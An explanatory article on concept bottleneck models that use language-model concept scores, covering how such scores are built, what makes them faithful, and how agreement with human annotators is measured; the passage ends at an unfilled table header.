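# Faithfulness of concept scores that language models produce in concept bottleneck models

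## What is a concept bottleneck with language-model scores?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first scores an input on a list of named properties that people can judge, called concepts, and then computes the prediction from those scores alone. If the input is a restaurant review, the concepts might be food quality and service, and the model might predict the number of stars the reviewer gave. The value a text gets for one concept is its concept score. What the model has to predict, here the star rating, is the task label, and the simple formula that turns scores into a prediction is the prediction head. For text, the scores now often come from a large language model, a neural network such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that has learned from large amounts of writing and can answer questions in ordinary prose. People can still read the head's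 formula, but they can't see how the language model arrives at the scores.

### Scores first, then the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They credit versions from 2009, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. Their two image tasks were grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and naming the species of a bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A function *g* maps the input *x* to the concept scores, and a function *f* maps the scores to the prediction, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Other neural networks also compute layers of intermediate numbers, but nobody can say in advance what any one of those numbers stands for. In a concept bottleneck, each number is named after a concept, and the name is partly justified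 because *g* is trained to match labels for that concept. For the x-rays, those labels are a radiologist's judgement of every finding in every image.

Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train the two functions. In the independent version, *f* learns from the human judgements while *g* learns to reproduce them. In the sequential version, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from *g*'s output, including its mistakes. In the joint version, both learn at once, and a weight sets how much agreement with the human judgements counts relative to accuracy on the final label. On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The sequential and joint models had a root mean squared error of 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model's error rate in identifying species was 19.9%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network and about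 24% for the independent and sequential models.

In exchange, the user can intervene on the concept scores. An expert who disagrees with a score can replace it by hand, and *f* recomputes the prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by substituting the true values for the model's own, and correcting two findings per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such an intervention changes a number inside the model and implies nothing about causes in the knee. It also depends on the score measuring the concept it is named for. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with very little weight on the human judgements, its scores drifted away from the true findings, and substituting the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

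Simulated corrections are always right, but people's corrections are not. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in total. In one, people sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and the model's concepts were cues such as time pressure. In the other, they sorted photographs of two sparrow species by features such as a striped chest. About a third of the participants who could change the scores never did. On the emails, decisions were right 82% of the time when participants changed at least one score and 83% when they changed none. On the sparrows, the figures were 88% and 79%. Bogani and colleagues recommend concepts that are as objective as possible, since a stripe is easy to see and time pressure is partly a matter of opinion. Their design cannot quite show that objectivity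 caused the difference, because participants also knew emails far better than sparrows, and those who changed scores may have been more motivated. Still, most concepts people want to score in text seem to be partly a matter of opinion, as time pressure is.

### The Text Bottleneck Model

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) extended the design to text in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. Their Text Bottleneck Model uses GPT-4, rather than people, to choose the concepts and score the text on them.

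Each concept is a record with six fields. Ludan and colleagues give the example of a product's build quality. The first two fields are the concept's name and a description, which here covers craftsmanship, durability and materials. The third is the question for the annotator (whoever or whatever assigns the scores, in this case GPT-4): what does the review say about the build quality of the product? The fourth lists the possible answers, which are positive, negative, uncertain and not applicable. The fifth is a response guide that explains when each answer applies. For example, "flimsiness" counts as negative, and a review with both praise and complaint counts as uncertain. The sixth maps the answers to numbers: +1 for positive, −1 for negative and 0 for the other two.

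The system writes these records itself over 30 rounds, starting from an empty list. In each round it picks out training texts that have similar concept scores and that the current model gets wrong, and it prompts GPT-4 for a concept that would separate them. For example, if the list holds only atmosphere and food quality, a three-star review that praises both but complains of a short menu has the same scores as a five-star review that praises everything. Adding menu variety as a concept separates them. A second prompt repairs badly built records, such as those with overlapping answers or a leading question like "Is the product expensive?". The new concept stays on the list if it improves the predictions by more than a set threshold.

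The system scores texts by sending GPT-4 a prompt with one concept record and a small batch of texts. For each text, the prompt tells GPT-4 to extract snippets that could support each possible answer, weigh them against the response guide in a few sentences, and then give its answer. Ludan and colleagues call this zero-shot because GPT-4 sees no scored examples of the concept it is scoring, although the prompt always includes one worked example about build quality. If the reply does not parse, the system assigns a score of 0. A 0 can therefore mean that the text never mentions the concept, that it is vague, that it mixes praise and blame, or that the reply did not parse, and the head cannot distinguish these cases.

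The head is a linear regression when the task label is a number, such as a star rating, and a logistic regression when it is a category. It learns one weight per concept (for each category, if the label is a category) from the training texts, usually 250 of them. On CEBaB, a collection of OpenTable restaurant reviews rated from one to five stars, the Text Bottleneck Model had a mean squared error of 0.367, or a typical error of about 0.6 stars. GPT-4 did better when it predicted the stars directly after seeing ten examples (0.272), and BERT, an older and smaller language model, did worse after training on the same task (0.567). The bottleneck fell much further behind on fake news, with 75.5% accuracy compared with 95% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suspect that some tasks do not break down into concepts whose effects simply add up.

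### One review, four concepts

Take an invented review:

> The lamb was superb and so was the bread. Our waiter forgot the wine twice and never apologised. You have to shout to be heard. We will be back all the same.

The reviewer gave four stars. Suppose the concept list has four entries: food, service, noise (where +1 means pleasantly quiet) and ambiance (the look and feel of the room apart from the noise). The weights below are also invented, as is the starting value of 3.2 stars, which the head predicts for a review that scores 0 on every concept.

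| Concept | Supporting snippet | Answer | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | "The lamb was superb" | positive | +1 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Service | "forgot the wine twice" | negative | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Noise | "have to shout to be heard" | negative | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Ambiance | none | not applicable | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The prediction is 3.2 + 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0 = 3.3 stars. The weights explain the model as a whole (food matters most, noise least), and the contributions explain this one prediction. We can also use the sum to see how the prediction would change if a score were different. If the service were good, its score would be +1 and the prediction would rise to 4.5 stars.

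Now suppose GPT-4 had instead scored ambiance at −1 because a loud room is unpleasant. The prediction would be 2.8. A reader who checks the snippet would see that the complaint is about noise, which the model has already counted, and could reset ambiance to 0 to return the prediction to 3.3. This intervention on text works as intended because the reader can see the mistake by checking the snippet. The last sentence of the review fits none of the four concepts, so the head has no proper way to use it, although it is probably relevant to the four-star rating.

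### Asking the language model every time, or only once

In the Text Bottleneck Model, GPT-4 scores every new review once for each concept. Ludan and colleagues call this a limitation because the number of calls grows with the number of concepts, and they suggest training a smaller model to do the scoring. In this other way of using a language model as annotator, it labels only the training texts, and the smaller model learns from those labels to score new texts.

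*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses 476 concepts for a topic-classification dataset with 560,000 training texts. Scoring each text on each concept in a separate call to a language model would take more than 266 million calls. Batching several texts into a call, as Ludan and colleagues do, divides that number by the batch size. Sun and colleagues instead trained a smaller model to produce the scores, but getting its training labels from a language model was also impractical. They took the labels from a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text and a concept name into lists of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. This took about 1.6 hours on their largest datasets, whereas a language model with eight billion parameters needed 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

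De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, compared using Mixtral 8x7B to score every text with training a smaller network on Mixtral's labels. The smaller network's concept scores were generally less accurate than Mixtral's, but its final predictions were not always worse. With a linear head, accuracy on drug reviews was 66.5% with Mixtral and 61.8% with the smaller network, while on restaurant reviews it was 88.8% with Mixtral and 90.0% with the smaller network. The bottleneck in this system is not strict, because the predictions depend on more than the concept scores. A neural network sets the head's weights for each text from a numerical representation of the whole text.

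The choice affects how to interpret a score. With direct scoring, only the language model needs checking, and it can supply snippets. With a trained scorer, errors can come from the language model's labels or from the smaller model's approximation of them, and there are no snippets unless the smaller model is also trained to produce them.

### Hard and soft scores

The Text Bottleneck Model uses hard scores, which are categories, in this case +1, 0 or −1. Soft scores are graded, such as the 0.7 probability a model gives to the answer "yes", or a similarity like the one Sun and colleagues compute. Hard scores lose information, since a review that calls the lamb superb and one that calls it decent may both get +1 for food. A soft score can keep the difference, which usually helps the head.

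A soft score can also include information that doesn't belong to the concept. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of scoring whether a bird has a grey breast. A person would give a bird without one a 0, but a soft score might be 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head. The part of the model that predicts the species can then use the 0.2 as a hint. In the restaurant example, a soft score for ambiance might be 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral, only because the reviewer sounds content, and someone reading the score couldn't tell what the extra 0.1 meant.

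Soft scores also make interventions awkward, because the user has to decide which number means "yes". In the bird experiments, the sequential and joint models passed raw, unbounded scores to the head, so Koh and colleagues intervened by setting absent attributes to the 5th percentile of the training scores and present ones to the 95th, a choice they call ad hoc. When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

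### Why machines took over the annotation

Koh and colleagues noted that the main drawback of their design is that someone has to annotate the concepts in the training data. A hospital may already have such annotations for x-rays, but they rarely exist for text. De Santis and colleagues give the expense of producing them as the main reason concept models were slow to be applied to text.

Besides the cost of each label, human annotation more or less forces people to fix the list of concepts in advance, since each addition means another pass through every text. Feng and colleagues point out that for many tasks the list has no natural end. For predicting whether a patient will return to hospital, the candidates include smoking status, whether the patient has quit, and substance use in general. A language model can score a new concept as soon as somebody has written the question, so the list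 can grow by trial and error. One run of the Text Bottleneck Model tries up to 30 concepts on 250 training texts, which takes as many as 7,500 judgements, some of them for concepts that the system then discards. Hiring people to do this would be impractical. Concept lists proposed by language models have since become common, and *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) counts them among the usual starting points for text bottlenecks, along with lists that people write.

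Feng and colleagues also note that the switch brought problems, since language models hallucinate and can be inconsistent from one answer to the next. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that existing methods treat the labels as correct and have no valid way to express how uncertain each one is.

A more serious loss is the human judgements that tied each score to its name in the design of Koh and colleagues. Anyone could measure how well the scores matched their names by comparing them with human judgements on fresh examples. In the Text Bottleneck Model, only the wording of the prompt ties a score to its name. The weights are chosen to predict the stars as well as possible, and a concept is added to the list because it improves the prediction. This may be why some of the accepted concepts, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality", are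 close to being the task under another name. Good predictions don't show that the scores match their names. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied image models that learn their concepts from the labels of a vision-language model. They found that such models often predicted correctly from poor concept scores, and that concept quality and prediction quality were not strongly correlated.

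Suppose, for example, that GPT-4 gives the restaurant review a +1 for ambiance and cites "We will be back all the same" as support. The reviewer's only comment about the room is that it is loud, so the score is wrong. But the error raises the predicted rating from 3.3 to 3.8 stars, closer to the four the reviewer gave.

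## What makes a concept score faithful?

A concept score is faithful if the text affects it only through the concept it is named after. An ambiance score should change when the reviewer's description of the room changes, and the reviewer's plan to return should make no difference to it. The +1 for ambiance was wrong because its snippet is about coming back.

Taken literally, this definition includes some useless scores. A score of 0 for every review meets the definition because it depends on nothing in the text. The definition also doesn't cover how the head uses the score. It helps to split the question into four conditions: validity, reliability, selectivity and use.

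### The four conditions

A score is valid if it matches the concept as people define it. Social scientists have long worried about validity because they measure things like ideology that nobody can observe directly. Many of them now use language models as annotators. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 such uses in 27 papers from leading journals. In more than three quarters of the uses, the researchers compared the model's scores with existing measurements of the same concept, mostly human ones. In eight of the uses, they reported no check.

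Agreement with people is evidence of validity, but people and models can share a mistake. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge romantic attraction from speed-date transcripts. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both apparently took negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction. Attraction exists outside the transcript, so ratings of it can be checked against what the daters did. A score for the food quality that a review describes can be checked against little besides careful readers' interpretations of the text, so agreement should count for more there.

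Reliability means that the same text gets the same score from equivalent prompts and from repeated runs. Human coding has no close equivalent to differences between prompts, which *What Is Actually Being Annotated? (2026)* treats as a new source of variation in labels, under the name inter-prompt reliability. Reliability is easy to check because it requires no human labels, but it proves little by itself, since an annotator that gives every review a +1 is perfectly reliable.

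Selectivity means that the score depends on nothing in the text except the concept. Two reviews that describe equally good food should get the same food score, even if one reviewer loved the evening and the other hated it. A perfectly selective food score still predicts the rating, because better food leads to higher ratings, but it contains no information that the food doesn't account for. Extra information about the rating is task leakage, and extra information about other concepts, such as service or noise, is inter-concept leakage.

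Desai and colleagues recommend a check of this kind, which measurement theorists call discriminant validity. In their example, an annotator scores how safe people feel in their neighbourhood, and the researcher checks whether it reports a safety concern in posts that are negative about the neighbourhood but don't mention one. Image models have failed a similar check. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites an experiment in which Raman and colleagues masked the part of a picture that showed a concept, and concept bottleneck models still produced values for it.

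The last condition, use, is that the head should use each score as the concept's name suggests. This can fail even when every score is perfect. Suppose the list contains both food quality and "Overall Restaurant Quality", a concept that the Text Bottleneck Model accepted. The weight on food quality then measures how much it adds once overall quality is known, which may be close to nothing, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that diners don't care about food.

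*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) gives an extreme case of misuse from image models. Its bottlenecks compute concept scores from the internal activations of a pretrained network. Scores that are random mixtures of those activations mean nothing, whatever their names, but with enough of them a head can recover the activations and predict about as well as the original network. The proof assumes that the activations lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than there are scores. A head can recover much less from a few dozen scores of +1, 0 or −1.

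### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led to the prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge might rely on it to understand why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

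Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be verified. For a concept bottleneck, half of the claim is true by construction. The sum in the restaurant example is the computation itself, so it shows exactly how the scores lead to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations generally approximate a model and therefore must be wrong for some inputs. Their argument does not apply to the sum, but it does apply to the concept names. "Food" is a one-word summary of whatever GPT-4 did with the review, and it may fit some reviews better than others. This is why they want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A score could be faithful enough to use on plain reviews but not on sarcastic ones.

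They also rule out human judgement and human labels as tests of faithfulness, because these bring in people's ideas of what the model should do. That seems to conflict with validity, which needs human labels. I think the conflict disappears once we separate two claims that a score's name implies. One is that the number is right about the food, which people can check. The other is that the number is right because of the food, which a comparison with human labels can't settle.

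*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning (2025)* reports that the strongest models can reliably quote evidence from a document, so a snippet quoted in support of a concept score will usually be a real piece of the text. This does not establish that the score is faithful, because even a relevant quotation may not have influenced it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested something similar to snippets, the citations that a model attaches to its answers when it answers from a set of passages. They copied four words from a sentence of the model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, then asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and had cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary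 of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. The added words caused the move, since the model reproduces its original answer and citations without them. This was a small model from 2024, but *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which introduced the test, found a rate of 12% for the much larger Command R+.

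The Text Bottleneck Model's prompt makes GPT-4 write the snippets before the answer, so the snippets can influence the answer. But GPT-4 processes the whole review before it writes the first snippet, so its choice of snippets may already reflect the review's general tone. Pita thinks quoted passages make a score auditable, but that an audited route to a score can still be the wrong one. *NeuroFaith (2025)* goes further by measuring what share of the concepts in a model's explanation matter to its internal computation. This requires access to the model's internals, which people who use GPT-4 through a paid service don't have.

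### Three annotators of food quality

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 restaurant reviews, half describe good food and half describe bad food. The task label is whether the rating is high or low. Food quality matches the rating in 800 reviews. In the other 200, 100 reviewers liked the food but gave a low rating, and 100 disliked it but gave a high one.

Three annotators score the food as good or bad. The careless annotator gives the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, with new random errors on each run. The sentiment annotator ignores the food and reports whether the reviewer was happy overall, which here matches the rating exactly. The near-perfect annotator is right except in 30 of the 200 conflicting reviews (15 of each kind), where it gives the answer that fits the rating. The head is a linear formula that predicts the chance of a high rating from the food score alone, so its weight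 is the difference in that chance between reviews scored good and reviews scored bad. With correct scores, the weight would be 0.60.

| | Careless | Sentiment | Near-perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Same answer on a second run | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors where food and rating go together | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Errors where food and rating conflict | 20% | 100% | 15% |
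| Weight of food in the head | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The careless annotator is unreliable and only moderately valid, but it is selective, because nothing in the review except the food affects its answers. The head's weight on food has the right sign but is too small. The majority answer from nine runs of this annotator would be right about 98% of the time.

The sentiment annotator is perfectly reliable, since nine runs would all give the same answer. It is neither valid nor selective, although it agrees with people as often as the careless annotator does. Its weight of 1.00 suggests that diners care only about food. It also gives the best predictions, because its food score is the same as the rating. A system that keeps whichever concepts improve the predictions would select this annotator over one that scored the food correctly.

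The near-perfect annotator meets the reliability condition and nearly meets the validity condition. But it fails on selectivity, because all of its errors shift scores towards the rating, which inflates the weight of the food concept by a tenth.

No single test detects all three annotators' faults. Repeated runs reveal only the careless annotator. Measuring agreement with people doesn't distinguish the careless annotator from the sentiment annotator, and it makes the near-perfect one look fine. Comparing error rates between the two groups of reviews reveals the sentiment and near-perfect annotators but not the careless one, whose errors are equally common in both. That comparison also takes many human labels, because only a fifth of the reviews are conflicting. A random check of 50 reviews would find no errors by the near-perfect annotator about one time in five. A more direct test is to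 change what a review says about the food, leave the rest alone, and see whether the score changes to match.

An error of a tenth may not matter for one concept, but if the scores for ten concepts on a list all err towards the rating, the errors add up. Systematic errors have also caused problems in practice. Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen codes written by sociologists. The models were much less accurate than the near-perfect annotator, and for ten of the codes their errors depended on who was speaking. For low educational ambition, the errors were 48% more negative for refugees than for hosts, and such errors were large enough to reverse the relationship a researcher would report. A smaller model trained on the human codes had biased errors on only one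 of the nineteen, so the task itself was probably not the cause.

### When there is no single right score

Unlike the imaginary reviews, real reviews often have no single correct answer for food. "The lamb was decent for the price" might be praise or a polite complaint, and two careful readers could disagree about it without either being wrong. For such reviews, we need to define more exactly what a valid score should match.

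One option is to define the concept precisely enough to remove the disagreement. The response guides in the Text Bottleneck Model partly do this. In 29 of the 50 uses that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers gave no definition beyond a word or short phrase. People can often work with that because they share training or can talk to each other, but when a model fills in the meaning, nobody can trace whose meaning it is. Desai and colleagues add that the definition doesn't always have to go into the prompt, since its main purpose is to give the researcher something to check the scores against.

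The alternative is to accept the vagueness and let the concept come in degrees. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define a concept as a relation between a word and the set of things it applies to. A name is right for a variable if the two pick out the same things. Where membership is uncertain, they use a probability instead of yes or no, so an object may belong to "red" with probability 0.9. For the lamb, a score of 0.6 could then be exactly right. But it could mean that six readers in ten would call the food good, that the annotator is 60% sure, or that the food was slightly above average. A user who wants to correct the score needs to know which of these it means.

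Vagueness also makes selectivity harder to define. People probably judge food more kindly after a pleasant evening, an example of the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgements of separate properties. If human readers do this too, a score that matches their judgements will include some of the halo effect. Whoever defines the concept has to decide whether "food quality" means what readers say about the food or what they would say if they could ignore everything else.

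### How much must a score leave out?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the strictest view of selectivity. Ordinary training optimizes each score to predict its concept, so the score has to contain all the information about the concept, but it can also contain more. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still predict its concept perfectly. The paper therefore requires each score to be minimal, meaning that once the concept is known, the score should give no further information about the input. The paper writes this as *I*(*Z*; *X* | *C*) = 0, where *Z* is the score, *X* the input, *C* the concept, and *I* the amount of information that one quantity gives about another.

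They enforce this with a penalty during training that pushes each score towards a value that depends on the concept label alone. In one experiment, the model had to name the shape of an object in a picture, and the listed concepts were only weak predictors of shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck got 99.9% of the shapes right. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%. Both versions predicted the concepts perfectly, so the ordinary model must have passed most of its information about shape through scores named for other concepts. On the bird photographs, where the concepts are much more informative, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

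Hard scores limit the problem but don't solve it. A score with three possible values can't encode a whole review, but two values are enough for the sentiment annotator to record the review's overall sentiment instead of the requested concept.

The minimal standard also depends on how fine the concept labels are. Suppose the only labels for food are good and bad, and a soft score is higher for "superb" lamb than for "decent" lamb. Both reviews have the label good, so the difference between their scores counts as excess information, and the penalty would push the model to remove it, even though the difference is entirely about food. Finer labels would fix this, but someone would have to decide how much better "superb" is than "decent".

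## How well do language models agree with human annotators?

Researchers usually test whether a concept score measures the concept it is named for by comparing the language model's scores with human scores for the same sample of texts and measuring how often they agree. The agreement rate is hard to interpret without context, because 95% can be poor and 38% can be about as good as another person would achieve.

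### Four measures of agreement

Exact match is the share of texts on which the annotator and the human reference give the same answer. It is easy to understand but can be misleading when a concept is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 restaurant reviews complain about noise. The model finds 25 of these complaints and reports another 25 in reviews that have none. Exact match is 95%, although the model missed half of the real complaints and half of the complaints it reported were false.

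| | People: complaint | People: no complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Model: complaint | 25 | 25 |
| Model: no complaint | 25 | 925 |

The model and the human annotators agree on 950 of the 1,000 reviews, an exact match of 95%. But the model missed half of the complaints the annotators found, and the annotators found no complaint in half of the reviews where the model reported one. A model that always answered "no complaint" would also get 95%.

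Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each side answered at random but kept its own frequencies of "yes" and "no". In the example, both sides report a complaint in 5% of reviews, so *p*ₑ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is then 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model that never reports a complaint has a kappa of 0.

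In this example, kappa is also roughly the share of the concept's effect that the prediction head would recover. If reviews with a noise complaint get one star less on average and the model's errors are random, the reviews that the model marks as complaints would get only 0.47 stars less than the others, because half of the marked reviews contain no complaint. The head would therefore learn a bit less than half of the true effect, despite the 95% agreement.

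Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it ignores constant differences. If the model rated food one point lower than people did on every review, the correlation would be 1 and the exact match would be 0. The head would predict just as well, because it would learn a different intercept. But the scores would make the food seem worse than people rated it, and anyone who replaced a score by hand would be using a different scale from the one the head learned.

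In the Text Bottleneck Model, exact match and correlation can also differ because exact match compares the answers in words, while correlation compares the numbers they are converted to. "Uncertain" and "not applicable" both become 0, so confusing them lowers the exact match but doesn't change the correlation.

Cohen's kappa only works for two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, allows for texts that some annotators skipped, and can count nearby ratings on an ordered scale as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define it as one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement within texts to the disagreement that the overall mix of labels would produce by chance. For the noise example, alpha is also about 0.47.

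### The human ceiling

Human annotators disagree with each other, which limits how closely any model can agree with them. If three readers each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a review praises the food, and their errors are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of the reviews (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that is always right agrees with any one reader 90% of the time and with the majority of the three about 97% of the time, so its result depends on which human reference the researcher picked. The model can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it adds no errors of its own.

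Human annotators agree with each other much more on some tasks than on others, which limits how closely a model can be expected to match them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six language models with human annotators on ten datasets. In one dataset, annotators chose from 16 types of relation between two associated words, such as "shark" and "sharp". Two annotators chose the same type only 33% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority answer on 38% of the items, which was enough to qualify as a substitute for a human annotator. In another dataset, crowd workers marked the sentiment of restaurant reviews towards food, service, noise and ambiance. Two workers agreed 86% of the time. The small model Mistral 7B matched the majority on 78% of these items but did not qualify.

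### Could the model replace one of the annotators?

Calderon and colleagues reached these verdicts with the alternative annotator test, which leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. The test needs at least three annotators and, for most tasks, 50 to 100 texts.

For example, three readers score the food in "The lamb was decent for the price". Ann and Ben give +1, Carla gives 0, and the model gives +1. When Carla is left out, the model agrees with both Ann and Ben while Carla agrees with neither, so the model does better than Carla on this text. When Ann is left out, she and the model both agree with Ben and disagree with Carla, so they tie. The same happens when Ben is left out.

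For each excluded annotator, the researcher calculates the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model wins the comparison if a statistical test shows that its share is larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several tests at once.

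The test requires evidence that the model falls short by less than the allowance. Suppose that, over 100 texts, the model does better than Ann on 10, Ann does better on 10, and they tie on 80. With an allowance of 0.1, or 10 points, the model wins. If Ann does better on 14 texts and the model still does better on 10, the model doesn't win. The gap of 4 points is well within the allowance, but with only 100 texts, a true gap of 10 points could easily produce an observed gap that small.

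The test's results depend heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models and found that almost every model passed on every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and almost none passed on any dataset with one below 0.05. Setting the allowance by cost also makes the test most lenient when the human labels are best, since experts are the most expensive. This makes sense for deciding whom to hire, but less sense for a concept bottleneck, because the cost of an expert doesn't affect whether a score measures the concept it is named after.

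When a concept is rare, a model can also pass without using the text. In the noise example, suppose three readers who never make mistakes label 100 reviews, five of which contain a complaint. A model that always answers "no complaint" ties with each reader on 95 reviews and loses on five. The gap of 0.05 is far enough below the 0.1 allowed for crowd workers to satisfy the statistical test, so the model passes. Calderon and colleagues point out the same flaw in a dataset of summaries that experts rated for consistency, where 89% of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B passed on consistency and the stronger models didn't, apparently because Mistral also gave mostly 5s. They propose weighting the texts so that each answer counts equally overall. With this change, the model that always answers "no complaint" would fail.

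This matters for text bottlenecks because many concepts on a list will be absent from most texts. A small random sample also contains few cases of a rare concept. Five complaints, for example, are too few to show whether a model can recognise complaints. Researchers can add texts that are likely to contain the concept, as long as they don't use the model under test to choose them.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version of the test that doesn't require the same people to label every text. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by less than 10%. The allowed drop in alpha is therefore smaller when people agree more. If human alpha is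 0.90, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.89, and if human alpha is 0.20, it must stay above 0.12.

Alpha is also lower for a model that never reports a complaint. In the noise example, replacing one perfect reader with such a model would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In 2023, Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's concept scores with those of 98 students from a graduate AI class, who scored texts on the same concepts for extra credit. On restaurant reviews, the median concept had a correlation of 0.814 between GPT-4 and the students, and an exact match rate of 0.893. On fake news, the medians were 0.317 and 0.549. The means on restaurant reviews were lower, at 0.759 and 0.824, so a few concepts had much lower agreement than the rest.

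Ludan and colleagues attribute most of the drop on fake news to concepts that are hard to measure, and give "Fact Checking" as an example. GPT-4 claimed that a text could be fact-checked although it had no access to outside sources. It read the article correctly, but the answer depended on facts that the article did not contain. Other concepts in their fake-news prompt, including "Misleading Information" and "unverified sources", have the same problem. By contrast, a review that says the lamb was superb contains everything an annotator needs to score the reviewer's opinion of the food.

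Disagreement among the students may explain part of the mismatch between their answers and GPT-4's. When the students had no clear majority on a text, Ludan and colleagues set the human answer to "uncertain", so GPT-4 lost a point if it gave a definite answer. The exact match of 0.549 could therefore mean that GPT-4 was often wrong or that the students often disagreed. Separating these explanations requires knowing how often the students agreed with each other.

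By 2025, language models could label restaurant reviews with little difficulty. In Calderon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o matched the crowd workers' majority on 90% of the food, service, noise and ambiance labels and won its comparisons with nine of the ten workers. In Omar and colleagues' study, all eleven text models passed the test on restaurant reviews from the same collection, CEBaB. The human panels had an alpha of 0.72, and replacing one person with a model raised it to between 0.77 and 0.79. A Llama model with three billion parameters did almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

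Very different models do almost equally well on CEBaB, probably because its reviews are easy to annotate. Some models may also have seen its labels in training, since the dataset has been public since 2022. Calderon and colleagues raise this possibility for popular public datasets in general. The easy reviews limit what CEBaB can show about text bottlenecks, because almost any annotator does well on its concepts.

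Omar and colleagues tested 18 models across all 20 of their datasets, which also cover images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. The higher figure is somewhat generous, because trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. All eleven text models failed on hate speech, persuasion and loneliness.

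### What kinds of concept do well?

Omar and colleagues report the alpha of the mixed panel for each of eleven text models. The table gives the lowest and highest values for seven of their datasets.

| What the annotators judged | People only | Weakest model in the panel | Strongest model in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
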